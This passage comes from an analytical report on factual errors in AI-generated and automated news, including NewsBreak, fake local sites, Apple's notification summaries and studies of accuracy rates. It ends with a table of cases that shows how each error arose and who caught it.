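Even if every error came from the charities, NewsBreak had less excuse than the AP had for the Netflix story. The AP's data came from a company that supplied it for use in news stories, while NewsBreak took information from pages written by people who had not agreed to supply a news service and may not have known that NewsBreak was using their pages. NewsBreak could have confirmed the time of a distribution by calling Food to Power before announcing it.

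The defence also does little to explain the later failures. NewsBreak had had a written complaint from the food bank since 30 January, but people still arrived at the wrong time in February and March. A complaint can prevent further errors only if someone reads it and can stop the program from repeating them. Early in March the company added a homepage notice that its content "may not always be error-free", which was unlikely to help people decide when to go to the food bank.

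### Enfield, Connecticut, and Enfield, London

In November 2026 Alice Brooker reported in Press Gazette that a group of AI-generated local news sites was mixing up British and American places. Tameez (2026), in *A group of AI-generated local news websites*, gives an example from the site London News North, which published a story about a school that was to become apartments for older people in Enfield, a borough of north London. The story had apparently come from Greenwich Time, a Connecticut daily, and concerned the town of Enfield in that state.

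It is unclear how the site chose this story, but a search for the names of London boroughs would explain it. Such a search would find Enfield in the text and Greenwich in the newspaper's name. A language model instructed to write for Londoners might then have stated the wrong city as fact.

Unlike the error in Bridgeton, this one involved a project that was apparently real, and most of the details could have been correct. A Londoner who read about it would probably have been confused at worst. The same mistake in a warning about contaminated water or an escaped prisoner could alarm people an ocean away from the danger.

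Researchers call this problem geoparsing, which means finding place names in a text and matching them to points on a map. *Towards efficient and accessible geoparsing of UK local media* reviewed earlier studies of local media and found that they did little to distinguish places with the same name and often tested their methods inadequately. It provides British local news articles with hand-labelled places for measuring how well language models geoparse.

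London News North could have avoided this error without advanced geoparsing by holding any story that came from an American newspaper. That rule would also have held a few genuine stories about Londoners abroad, but an editor could have released those in seconds. It would not have prevented the error by the Sacramento Bee's wildfire bot, which apparently mixed up two American counties.

### Invented officials and borrowed bylines

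In *London news website publishes misleading 'AI-generated fiction'*, Tobitt examined North London News's coverage of Barnet in late 2025. A story about the council's rejection of 1,485 homes named a planning chair who had stopped being a councillor several years earlier and a vice-chair who was a councillor in neighbouring Hertfordshire. A story about another housing plan mentioned a residents' association and its chair, but Tobitt could find no sign of either.

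The rejected-homes story attributed some of its information to reporters named Jane Doe and John Smith, which are standard placeholder names. An editor would have caught the first two errors by checking Barnet's list of councillors, and should have been suspicious of the reporters' names without looking anything up.

The AI tool left a line in the housing plan story about how it would use some "key points" to write a "comprehensive news report", which suggests how such details got there. If the tool had only a few points to expand into a long article, it would have been prone to invent the rest, as NewsBreak's tool was when it worked from snippets. Several stories also had the subheading "Inverted Pyramid Structure", a term for putting the most important facts first. Anyone who read the finished stories would have noticed this leftover text, just as they would have noticed Gannett's missing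 mascots.

Such obvious traces are not typical. David Floyd, who runs a company that publishes real local papers in north London, worried that the invented material would mislead readers because it appeared alongside broadly correct points.

Some sites of 2026 gave false information about their own staff. On centraljersey.com, which once served several New Jersey newspapers, at least three journalists had recent bylines on stories they had not written, next to photographs of other people. Binswanger and Comber-Wilen (2026), in *Are AI bots running these Philadelphia and New Jersey news sites?*, spoke to Steven Bassin, a sports reporter who had left almost four years earlier but whose name was on an October 2026 story about the footballer Lionel Messi. They raise the possibility that AI wrote the new stories but don't identify who was responsible for them.

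A real reporter's name is more convincing than an invented one, because a reader who looks it up will find a real career. The South Florida Standard used an invented editor-in-chief, generated with AI and given a portrait and 15 years of experience. The site disappeared after journalists investigated it, according to PetaPixel's *These Reporters Working at Local Florida News Website Were Actually AI-Generated* (2026).

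### Local knowledge and distribution

The stories about the district attorney, the Bridgeton shooting and the Enfield school were spelled and structured like ordinary local news, so a reader elsewhere had little reason to doubt them. But each had a central error that a well-informed local person could have spotted or quickly checked. A reader spotted the one in San Mateo County, and the police spotted the one in Bridgeton. There is no sign that Hoodline, NewsBreak or London News North had anyone with local knowledge read the stories before publication.

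Platforms that recommend news made this absence harder to see. The Techdirt writer found the Hoodline story in Google News recommendations, where it looked like a major development in local politics. 404 Media's *Google News Is Boosting Garbage AI-Generated Articles* had reported other AI rewrites there. Google replied that it tried to address spam but did not focus on whether a person or an AI wrote an article.

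That policy is defensible because a rule against all automated text would also exclude the AP's earnings stories. But a platform that ignores how a story was produced needs some other evidence that the publisher checks its facts. Fluent prose and a local title are not enough, because a language model can easily produce both.

NewsBreak rewrote stories, accepted them from outside sites and recommended them to users by location, so no separate distributor could turn a story down. Tobitt reports that in Britain, new websites promoting fake news have had millions of views through Google Discover, which recommends articles to people who haven't searched for them. A site can therefore find readers without first earning a reputation in the place it claims to cover.

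In October 2026, Huo (2026) reported in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* on sites of unknown origin that were targeting important US House races. ChatGPT drew on these sites in its answers, while Google's products avoided promoting them, so better screening is evidently possible, at least for sites like these. Screening matters even more for chatbots, because someone who reads only the answer never sees the odd author photographs or the small "AI" badge that might have made them doubt the site.

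## Apple's automatic summaries of news alerts

Apple's summaries of news alerts appeared only on the phones that generated them, whereas Hoodline and NewsBreak published their errors on pages that other people could read. From October 2024, recent iPhones could use a language model to condense several alerts into one line, which they displayed beside the publisher's logo. That December, BBC readers received a summary falsely stating that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the American health insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. The BBC had never reported this.

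### How the phone makes a summary

News apps send alerts that appear on a locked phone. If three alerts from the same app are waiting, Apple Intelligence, the company's suite of AI tools, summarises all three at the top of the stack, according to iDownloadBlog's *How to turn off Apple Intelligence Notification Summary on iOS and Mac*. It also shortens single long alerts. At first, only a small icon of an arrow and a few lines showed that software had written the text.

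The model runs on the phone. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) understood it to have three billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), which is small for a language model. Running it on the phone helps protect privacy, because the same feature summarises people's texts and emails. But it also means nobody at Apple or the publisher reads a summary before it appears.

Apple did not claim that anyone reviewed the summaries before users saw them. It tells users on its support page that they "should always check for appropriateness and accuracy", which makes the reader the only reviewer. A reader who checks a summary has to open the original alerts, so the summary saves no time.

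### How the headlines changed meaning

BBC News' *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts* reproduces the original Mangione alert, which began "CEO shooting suspect Luigi Mangione in angry outburst outside court" and added that he was fighting extradition to New York. The model reduced the alert's 19 words to four, "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". "CEO shooting suspect" means a man suspected of shooting a chief executive. The model apparently turned "shooting" into something Mangione had just done and, having dropped the chief executive, made Mangione the victim as well. The same line accurately summarised two other stories, about Syria and South Korea, which probably made the false one more believable.

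Apple's summary of a Telegraph headline changed its meaning only by deleting words. "Blow to Starmer as supermarket giant backs farmers over inheritance tax raid" became "Starmer backs farmers over inheritance tax raid". Without the supermarket, the British prime minister seems to have reversed his policy. As with Hoodline's story about the district attorney, checking the words against the source would not have exposed the error.

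Classic FM (2025), which republished a Sky News report on the Telegraph case, gives three more examples from Sky's own alerts. One alert said that Gisèle Pelicot, a French rape victim, had explained why she went to court "after convictions in mass rape trial". The summary said she "defended her convictions", which could have led readers to think she was the criminal, when the convictions were those of the men who raped her. In another alert, the British minister Jess Phillips said there could be a national inquiry into grooming gangs "if victims ask for one". The summary dropped the condition and suggested that she had called for an inquiry. The third alert reported that a prison officer filmed having sex with an inmate had received a 15-month sentence. The summary was accurate but omitted the sentencing, which was the news.

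Dropping a prefix from a news alert can change its meaning. *BBC Complains to Apple Over Misleading Shooting Headline*, a post on Nick Heer's blog Pixel Envy, describes a summary he received about a "vaccine lawyer" helping to pick health officials. The original story was about an anti-vaccine lawyer.

On 21 November 2024, the feature shortened a New York Times alert about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister to "Netanyahu arrested". BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* credits a screenshot of the summary to Ken Schwencke, who worked at the investigative site ProPublica and had built Quakebot a decade earlier.

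On 3 January 2025, a summary in the BBC News app said that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship. He had won only his semi-final, and the final was that evening. A summary in the BBC Sport app the same day correctly said that he would play Michael van Gerwen in the final. Littler won that match, so anyone who checked the false summary the next morning would have thought it was correct.

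The second half of the BBC Sport summary read "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay". Nadal is Spanish. The source appeared to be a story about João Lucas Reis da Silva, a gay Brazilian player, according to BBC News' *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final*. Cutting words from the alert can't explain this error unless the alert included Nadal's name. The model may have inserted the name of a much more famous player.

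The last widely reported failure came on 15 January, when the Washington Post's technology columnist, Geoffrey Fowler, received this summary of the paper's alerts: "Pete Hegseth fired; Trump tariffs impact inflation; Pam Bondi and Marco Rubio confirmed". Hegseth, Bondi and Rubio were Donald Trump's nominees for cabinet posts, and the Senate had not yet confirmed any of them. In *Apple is pulling its AI-generated notifications for news after generating fake headlines*, CNN's Reilly says that nothing in the summary was true, but Fowler (2025) lists only the claims about the three nominees as errors.

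It is not clear that the model confused one alert with another in any of these examples. Combining alerts did harm mainly because it left so few words for each. Snell (2025), in *Apple Intelligence summaries might get warning labels. That's not enough*, pointed out that a headline is already a summary, written by someone who has read the article. The model had only the headline, so it could not check who shot whom. Snell suggested giving it the full article instead.

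### Errors that left no public copy

Each summary depended on which alerts were waiting on a particular phone. If an app sends everyone the same ten alerts in a day, and each reader's stack contains two or more consecutive alerts, there are 45 possible stacks, each with its own summary. BBC Sport users also choose which sports to follow, which multiplies the possibilities. BBC News thought most people's summaries were probably unique.

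More than one person may have seen the same error, since the BBC said that "some" users had seen the false claims about Littler and Nadal. Nobody outside Apple knows how many. Tangermann wrote in *Apple's AI Is Constantly Butchering Huge News Stories* that the feature was sending false information to millions of users. Millions may well have had the feature, but there is no evidence that millions saw any one of these errors.

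The public knows about these errors through screenshots, and the BBC could not independently verify the one of the Netanyahu summary. People who already knew the news were the most likely to take a screenshot, and two of the best-known examples came from journalists. A reader who believed that Mangione had shot himself had no reason to take one. Chris Pepper, quoted in *Apple Intelligence News Notification Summaries* (Tsai, 2025), made the same objection to Apple's request that users report any "unexpected" summary, because people who don't notice an error won't report it.

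Apple's reporting button works only while the summary is on the screen, so a reader who discovers the mistake after clearing the alerts can no longer report it. The company's support staff can't see what the summary said. When the BBC covered the errors, Apple had not disclosed how many reports it had received.

The BBC couldn't correct the summaries either. It could publish a story saying that Mangione was alive, but it had no way to know which readers had seen the false line. CNET could reread its AI articles, but nobody can collect the summaries that iPhones displayed in December 2024. This is why people who used the feature could disagree so widely about its accuracy. Jason Snell wrote that it "frequently rewrites headlines to be wrong", while another technology writer, John Gruber, called the mistake rate "very low", though neither had a count of errors.

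Apple could have estimated the error rate before release by running old news alerts through the model and having people compare the summaries with the originals. It is not publicly known whether Apple did so. Apple did have a public warning, because Fowler had noted errors in his review of a test version in the summer of 2024. One summary he received wrongly stated that Trump had endorsed Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president.

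### From the first complaint to the suspension

Apple Intelligence became available in Britain on 11 December 2024. The BBC complained about the Mangione summary that week, and Apple declined to comment. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders called on Apple to remove the feature, according to Silicon UK's *Journalism Group Calls On Apple To Remove AI Feature*.

Apple did not respond publicly until 6 January 2025, after the Littler and Nadal errors. It said that a software update "in the coming weeks" would make clearer when Apple Intelligence had written the text. Apple also pointed out that the feature was optional and still in beta testing. This was a weak excuse, because Apple had been advertising it heavily as a reason to buy its latest phones. Users had to turn on Apple Intelligence, but Michael Tsai understood that notification summaries were then on by default.

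Britain's National Union of Journalists and Alan Rusbridger, a former editor of the Guardian, also called for Apple to withdraw the feature, and Sky News raised its own concerns with the company. On 16 January, the day after Fowler's screenshot and about five weeks after the BBC's first complaint, Apple turned off summaries for news and entertainment apps in a test version of its next update, iOS 18.3. Ordinary users had to wait for the general release. BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* called the decision a rare U-turn.

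Apple turned off the summaries by App Store category, so Disney+ and GarageBand, Apple's music-making app, lost them too, according to iDrop News' *Apple Shuts Down AI News Summaries in Third iOS 18.3 Beta*. A news alert sent by email would presumably still have been summarized, because email apps belong to a different category. For apps that kept the feature, Apple put summaries in italics and warned in the settings that they might contain errors.

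### Labels or withdrawal

Gruber argued for labels in Daring Fireball's *Apple Claims It Will Soon ‘Further Clarify’ Which Notifications Are AI-Generated Summaries* (2025). He found the summaries very useful and called demands to remove the whole feature "hysterical nonsense". He agreed that the original icon had failed, since even users who knew the feature was in beta could reasonably take a line marked "BBC News" for the BBC's own words, but he thought a clear label would solve that problem. He opposed letting publishers opt out because he thought notifications belong to the person who receives them, and he compared this to email, where senders can't opt out of filtering.

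Reporters Without Borders objected to Apple's plan to label the summaries, saying that a label "just transfers the responsibility to users". This is the better argument about accuracy. Readers can learn from a label that Apple's software wrote the summary, which helps protect the BBC's reputation, but they still don't know whether Mangione shot himself. Because the same warning appears on every summary, true or false, readers will probably soon stop noticing it.

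However, the organisation also demanded that Apple keep the feature off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline, a standard no newspaper meets. It would have been reasonable to ask Apple to show that its summaries were about as accurate as the headlines they replaced, and Apple published no figures that would have let anyone judge this.

Gruber's argument about ownership is convincing as a case for letting readers have alerts summarised, but less so for letting Apple display a false statement beside the BBC's logo, because the BBC's reputation doesn't belong to the reader. Fowler complained that publishers had "no power" over what the phone did to their alerts. Snell's proposed opt-out for news apps would have given them some, while leaving the feature on for busy group chats, where a mistake usually matters less.

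Apple could also have shown the start of each headline and cut off the rest, as Mantia (2025) suggested in *AI Summaries*. Truncated headlines such as "CEO shooting suspect Luigi Mangione in angry outburst" and "Blow to Starmer as supermarket giant" are incomplete but not false. Truncation can also mislead if it removes an important qualification, but the remaining words are the publisher's own.

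The phone also had a safeguard that the AP and Gannett lacked. It could have shown the original alerts whenever a summary looked doubtful, without an editor. Apple could have held back any summary that reported a death, a shooting or an arrest, or that named someone who was not in the alerts. If this held back a correct summary, the reader would only have had to read three headlines.

### The return in iOS 26 and the position in 2026

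Apple restored news summaries in a test version of iOS 26 in July 2025 and said it had improved them, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025). They returned for all users when iOS 26 came out that autumn. Users can now turn news summaries on or off separately, and each one appears in italics with a line naming Apple Intelligence. AppleInsider found that news was the only category with a red warning on the setup screen: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information". Apple therefore still relied on labelling, though the labels were much clearer than in 2024. Publishers still seem to have no way to opt out.

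It is unclear how much the summaries themselves improved. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* reported that the test version still produced strange news summaries, but there has been no scandal comparable to the one in January 2025. That could mean the model makes fewer serious mistakes, or that readers now blame Apple for the mistakes and publishers complain less.

Outsiders can now test Apple's model directly, because the company lets other developers use it in their apps. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) reports a test on 900 social scenarios written to be ambiguous, in which Apple's model invented an association in 15% of its summaries. A Google model a third of its size did so in 6%, so small size alone doesn't explain the errors. Because the scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, the 15% is not an error rate for news alerts. But a publisher could run its own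 archive of alerts through the model if it could reproduce the instructions Apple uses for notifications.

The summaries still contained errors in 2026. That May a user posted a screenshot of a weather alert summarised as "Imbixtent light rain for the hour", and others reported made-up words such as "flemulating", according to *Is Apple Intelligence Making Up Words Now?* (2026). Nonsense words are easy to notice, but the user had not posted the original alert, so nobody else could tell what "imbixtent" was supposed to mean.

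Apple released a new generation of Apple Intelligence on 14 September 2026, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple's Siri AI, a profoundly more capable and personal assistant* (2026). In iOS 27, the Home app now combines related alerts from different household devices into one notification, according to release notes reproduced by iClarified (2026). Errors in these notifications will not put a news organisation's reputation at risk, so no news organisation will have a reason to complain about them.

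## How often published AI-written news is wrong

The best independent figures for newspapers come from Jenna Russell and six colleagues, in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. They found at least one factual error in 41 of 100 articles that a detection program had labelled AI-generated, and in 5 of 100 that it had labelled human-written. The accuracy figures from the AP and Lede AI were their own estimates, and nobody outside Apple knows what share of its news summaries were false.

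### How the researchers identified AI articles

The researchers started with 6,175 American newspaper websites and kept the 1,528 that were online and had a working RSS feed, a machine-readable list of a site's latest articles. About twice a week from 15 June to 15 September 2025, their software downloaded up to 50 recent articles from each site, for a total of 186,507.

Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, checked every article. It labelled 5.2% AI-generated and another 3.9% mixed, meaning that some passages looked human-written and others didn't. The combined share was 1.7% at papers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. Even among the smaller papers, a minority published most of the flagged articles. The average paper had an AI share of 8.5%, but half were below 3%.

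Bradley Emi and Max Spero, two of the paper's authors, created Pangram, so they have an interest in people trusting it. Emi says it wrongly flags about 0.001% of human-written news articles, which would be about two of the 186,507 articles in the collection. The paper's check of 4,344 newspaper opinion pieces from the last months of 2022 is a better test, because hardly anyone had access to ChatGPT then. Pangram flagged only five of them. Even if all five were mistakes, the same rate would produce about 215 false alarms in the collection, far fewer than the 17,059 articles Pangram flagged.

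GPTZero, a rival detector, agreed with Pangram on 490 of the 500 articles Pangram labelled human-written, but on only 392 of the 500 it labelled AI-generated. The researchers think the two programs probably treat mixed articles differently. That doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because the researchers counted GPTZero's "mixed" label as AI, so GPTZero must have labelled the other 108 articles human. Either GPTZero misses a lot of AI text or Pangram is less reliable than the 2022 test suggests.

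### How they checked the facts

The researchers then reviewed 200 articles by hand, 100 with each label. They did not check any mixed articles, so the 41% applies only to the 5.2% of articles that Pangram classified as entirely AI-generated.

The paper gives four examples of errors. The Advocate-Messenger, in an article about its own history, said it prints five days a week, but it prints two. Most of the quotations in a Suncoast News story about a board of commissioners meeting do not appear in the transcript. The Santa Fe Reporter gave 2030 as the expiry date of a programme that ends in 2027. The LA Sentinel reported that 52% of American women are on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The correct figure is 19%.

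The paper calls all these errors hallucinations, but a model may not have caused every one. The LA Sentinel's sentence, for example, begins "We know that", which sounds like speech. If it is a quotation, the speaker may have got the figure wrong and the article may have quoted them accurately. The errors in the human-written articles were presumably ordinary mistakes. The published abstract's ratio of 8.2 to 1 therefore compares factual errors of any origin.

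Russell and colleagues describe the check in only a few sentences. They don't explain how they picked the 200 articles, who reviewed them or whether the reviewers could see Pangram's label. A reviewer who knows that AI wrote an article may well search it harder for mistakes, which would exaggerate the gap. Mislabelled articles would usually narrow it, because they make the two groups more alike.

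The two groups probably differed in other ways. AI articles were more common at small papers, and in weather, health and science coverage. A small paper with few editors might make more mistakes whoever writes the first draft, and a health story contains more figures to get wrong than a report of a school concert. A fairer test would have matched each AI article with a human-written one on the same subject from a similar paper.

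Nobody knows whether an editor had read any of the 100 AI articles. When the researchers looked up the AI policies of 100 papers that had published a flagged article, 91 had no public policy, two banned AI and seven allowed it if staff verified the text. OregonLive tells readers that staff review its AI-drafted weather reports. The 41% therefore covers articles published after whatever checks their papers applied, if any. The rate could well be higher for articles published without review. The Advocate-Messenger's staff would know how often their own paper comes out, so its mistake is hard to explain if any of them read the article carefully.

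### The margin of error

With only 100 articles in each group, chance could have moved both figures considerably. A standard way to calculate the range is the Wilson interval. If a share p of n articles contain an error, the 95% confidence interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

The interval is 32% to 51% for the AI-generated articles and 2% to 11% for the human-written ones. These are far apart, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The size of the difference is much less certain. The interval around the ratio of 8.2 is wide, from about 3 to 20, because only five human-written articles were faulty. These calculations assume random samples and allow only for chance, so they can't correct for a reviewer who expected to find mistakes in AI text.

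If both samples were representative, about 4,000 of the 9,800 AI-generated articles and about 8,500 of the 169,000 human-written ones contained an error. If the mixed articles are excluded, AI would then have written about 5% of all articles and nearly a third of those with errors.

### What people named in newspaper stories report

Researchers have measured newspaper accuracy since 1936, when Mitchell Charnley pioneered asking the people in a story whether it was right. Neue Zürcher Zeitung's *More errors in US newspapers* (2006) describes a large survey of this kind by Scott Maier of the University of Oregon. He sent 4,800 articles from 14 American papers to each article's main sources, who found inaccuracies in 61% of the local news reports and features.

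Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl report in *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* that sources found factual errors in 60% of Swiss newspaper stories, compared with 48% of American ones. Maier worked on both studies, so the lower American figure presumably reflects a narrower definition of an error.

The two studies' error rates differ mainly because Maier asked the people in the stories, while Russell's team did the checking themselves. The 41% therefore doesn't show that AI is now more accurate than the reporters of 2005. The same comparison would mean that the share of human-written stories with errors fell from 61% to 5% in twenty years, which is hard to believe.

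A woman quoted in a local paper knows her age, her job title and what she told the reporter. An outsider often can't look these up, and can check only claims that have left a public record, such as a programme's expiry date or what was said at a transcribed meeting. But the woman may not notice a wrong figure in a paragraph about someone else, and she may report an error because she dislikes how the story portrays her.

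Reporters and models also tend to make different kinds of errors. Most of the errors that Maier's sources reported were minor, such as a wrong age or title, according to Slate. The Wilson Quarterly's *Forget the error* points out that some were outside the newspaper's control because another source had supplied bad information. A reporter who gets an age wrong has usually garbled something true, while a model can invent a quotation. A count of faulty stories gives both mistakes the same weight.

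A survey of sources would miss some of the worst hallucinations, because nobody can send a questionnaire to an invented person. The residents' association chair in North London News's housing story may have been such a person.

Maier's work also gives a rough idea of how many errors newspapers leave uncorrected. In a 2007 study he sent questionnaires on 3,600 articles, and about 70% of the recipients completed them. These respondents found 2,615 factual errors, and about half the stories had at least one. The papers corrected 23 of the flawed stories. Of 130 sources who said they had asked for a correction, only four got one.

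Although about half of the roughly 2,500 stories had errors, there were 23 corrections, a rate of 0.9%. That rate is close to the error rate the AP estimated for its automated earnings stories and to CNET's correction rate before its audit.

### Errors per story and errors per claim

All these studies count stories with at least one error, so long stories are at a disadvantage. Suppose a story makes k factual claims and each has the same independent chance q of being false. Then:

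share of stories with an error = 1 − (1 − q)^k

If a typical article makes 30 claims and only 1.7% of claims are false, 41% of articles will contain an error. A company could honestly advertise that 98% of its software's statements are true even though four in ten of its articles contain a mistake. For the human-written articles, the same calculation implies that 0.17% of claims are false.

One program can look much more accurate than another because its articles are shorter. With the same 1.7% chance of error per claim, only about 8% of match reports with five claims each would contain a mistake. The AP's short earnings stories have this advantage over a long feature, apart from any difference in the software.

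In reality, errors cluster within stories. A model that invents one quotation from a meeting may invent several, as in the Suncoast News story, and the share of false claims could then be well above 1.7%. Russell and colleagues did not count the claims in each article, so the true figure is unknown. Maier's 2007 respondents found about one error per story on average, but only half the stories had errors, so a flawed story had about two.

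### How AI assistants answer questions about the news

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, tested AI text that no editor reads before the user does. For their report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The questions came from real searches and included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each prompt also asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible.

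The team removed the assistants' names, and 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers. They judged accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the answer gave enough context. They also looked for editorialising, where an assistant adds a point of view that its source doesn't contain. They rated each criterion as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it "could materially mislead the reader", and the other criteria had a similar test.

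The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, while 20% of answers had problems with accuracy, including the accuracy of quotations. An answer could fail on sourcing because it gave no source, even if everything in it was true, so the 45% figure is not the share of answers that were false.

Gemini also raised the overall figure from about 34% to 45%. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, three times ChatGPT's rate. The four assistants had similar rates of accuracy problems, from 18% to 22%.

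Many of the inaccuracies were outdated facts. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope in late May 2025, although he had died on 21 April, and Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. Copilot also reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a 2006 BBC article. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a quotation, 12% had significant problems with the quotation's accuracy. Perplexity's answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham included two quotations that the BBC could not find anywhere and a third that differed from the original.

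The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. Between that round and the second, the share of answers in the BBC's tests with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, but chance could explain that drop because there were only 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. The first round also used paid versions of three of the assistants, so free versions may have improved more than the comparison suggests.

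The journalists worked for broadcasters that compete with the assistants for readers' attention and want more control over how AI companies use their stories. Hiding the assistants' names stopped the journalists from favouring one company, but they could still have been strict with all four. They didn't rate any answers written by human reporters, so the study can't show whether a journalist would have done better.

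It is also hard to generalise from the 2,709 answers, because they respond to only 30 questions and the results varied greatly between questions. Excluding sourcing issues, 48% of the answers on whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9% of those on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A different set of questions could have made the overall rate much higher or lower. The team had to choose the questions well in advance, which excluded most breaking news, a subject that assistants are known to handle poorly.

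### Measurements from 2026

The companies have replaced or updated several of these models since the test. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still cited the 45% figure, alongside a Reuters Institute finding that 10% of survey respondents now use chatbots for news.

In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, published a test of newer products. It used 30 questions built on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had shelled (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The six chatbots generally did better than the four search engines. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reported that the chatbots mostly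 debunked the falsehoods, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

This is encouraging, but the test measures whether a chatbot rejects a false premise that a government has spread widely. Fact-checkers have often written about such stories, so a chatbot with web access can find their work. It can't find fact-checks for a food bank's opening times or the name of a council's planning chair, the kind of details that local news sites got wrong.

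### Which figures can be compared

The safest comparisons are between results from the same study. Russell's team found far more errors in AI-generated articles than in human-written ones, a gap large enough that AI text in American papers was probably less accurate in summer 2025. Readers can also use the BBC/EBU figures to rank the four assistants as they were that spring, at least on those 30 questions.

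Comparing results across studies is much riskier. The 20% of assistants' answers with significant accuracy problems may be lower than the 41% of AI articles with errors partly because the journalists set aside mistakes that would not mislead anyone. They might have classed a wrong printing schedule as minor, while Russell's team counted it. Assistants' answers are also often shorter than newspaper articles, which gives the software fewer chances to make mistakes.

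None of the studies measured how many errors an editor's check removes. A publisher could find out by having someone fact-check a batch of AI drafts, giving the same drafts to editors who haven't seen the results, and counting the errors that remain after editing. To compare AI-written news with older journalism, researchers could send AI-written local stories, along with Maier's questionnaire, to the people named in them. They would have to count separately any letters returned because the person named doesn't exist.

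## How the errors arose, spread and were caught

In nine of the eleven cases below, a reader, a rival journalist, the police or a charity named in the story noticed the error before the publisher did.

| Case | Where the fault entered | Stories affected | Review claimed | Who noticed first | Time to detection | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP on Netflix, July 2015 | Feed and template: no adjustment for a stock split | 1 known, plus syndicated copies | Editors check some companies' stories | A Twitter user | Same day; exact time unknown | Correction; some copies stayed wrong |
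| Quakebot, June 2017 | Feed: USGS emails changed 1925 to 2025 | 1, plus a tweet | An editor reads every story | Unknown | 3 minutes at most | Correction; USGS changed its software |
| CNET, November 2022 to January 2023 | Language model drafts | 41 of 77 | An editor fact-checked every article | Futurism | At least 3 days for one article, perhaps 10 weeks for others | Audit, corrections, later rewriting |
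| Gannett sports, August 2023 | Template program: faulty new code and overused phrases | Unknown; at least 8 papers | Human oversight of AI content | Readers on X | Unknown; readers posted after about 2 days | Pause and corrections |
| NewsBreak on Bridgeton, December 2023 | Unknown; NewsBreak blamed an outside site | 1, plus copies | None known | Local police | 4 days at most | Deletion without a correction |
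| NewsBreak on two charities, early 2024 | The charities' own web pages, according to NewsBreak | 5 | None known | The charities | Unknown | Deletion |
| Hoodline, October 2024 | Language model misread its source | 1 known | "Human insight" at every stage | A reader who writes for Techdirt | Unknown | Unknown |
| Apple summaries, from October 2024 | Language model on the phone | Unknown | None | Users, including journalists | Unknown | Suspension, then return with labels |
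| Reuters on Nevada, December 2025 | Feed: false USGS detection | 1, plus syndicated copies | A reporter's byline | USGS seismologists | Same day; exact time unknown | Separate second story |
| Sacramento Bee earthquakes, March 2026 | Feed: false USGS detections | Several | Journalists reviewed the templates | SFist | Unknown; stories still online days later | None known |
| London News North, 2026 | AI rewriting or story selection | 1 known | Unknown | Press Gazette | Unknown | Unknown |

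### Shared faults and separate errors

Five of these errors began in a feed or a template program, where engineers could look for a defect. They found one in most cases, though not always quickly. A week after the Nevada alert, the head of the state's seismological laboratory had only a preliminary finding that a faulty power system at one station had played a role, according to a New York Times article in the AI Incident Database. By mid-January the USGS could explain the readings from all five stations.

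Errors can recur after their cause has been found. Waves from distant earthquakes made USGS software report nonexistent ones in California in March 2012, August 2012 and May 2015. The agency promised changes after the May 2015 error, but in November 2020 a real earthquake at Mina, Nevada, produced a false report of another near Olancha, California, about 200 kilometres away. The USGS errata also record that malfunctioning communications equipment caused many false reports around Yellowstone in February 2011. Much the same fault, in a different network, contributed to the Nevada alert almost fifteen years later.

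Shared faults are easier to notice because readers get more chances. Suppose that for any one faulty story there is a 1% chance that a reader spots the error and tells the publisher. If a template defect puts the same error into 250 stories, the chance of at least one report is:

1 − (1 − 0.01)^250 = 92%

Once a reader reports an error in one of 250 stories that share a defect, the publisher can check the other 249 for it. If a language model instead makes a different error in each of 250 stories, readers will report two or three of them on average, and those reports will hardly help the publisher find the rest.

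Someone then has to check the stories one by one, as CNET's staff did. Menno van den Bos, a journalist at the Dutch newspaper NRC, examined the blog of Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor of the paper who had used chatbots to summarise reports. He found quotations he couldn't verify in 15 of 53 posts, according to *AI in journalism*, Press Gazette's running list of mistakes involving AI (Tobitt, 2026). Vandermeersch had discovered invented quotations in two articles months earlier but had not corrected them.

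Two cases don't fit the pattern. A language model produced Hoodline's false report of a murder charge, but the error probably had a repeatable cause in how the program read its source. The Netflix error came from a feed and a template, but it appeared in only one known story, so nobody could have found it by noticing that it repeated.

Publishers' responses also reflected this difference. The AP and the Los Angeles Times each corrected a story and kept their programs running. CNET paused its tool and Apple switched off its news summaries, since neither could fix its errors by repairing a single defect. Gannett's code could be fixed, but the company also paused its program, probably partly because of public ridicule.

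### Who noticed first

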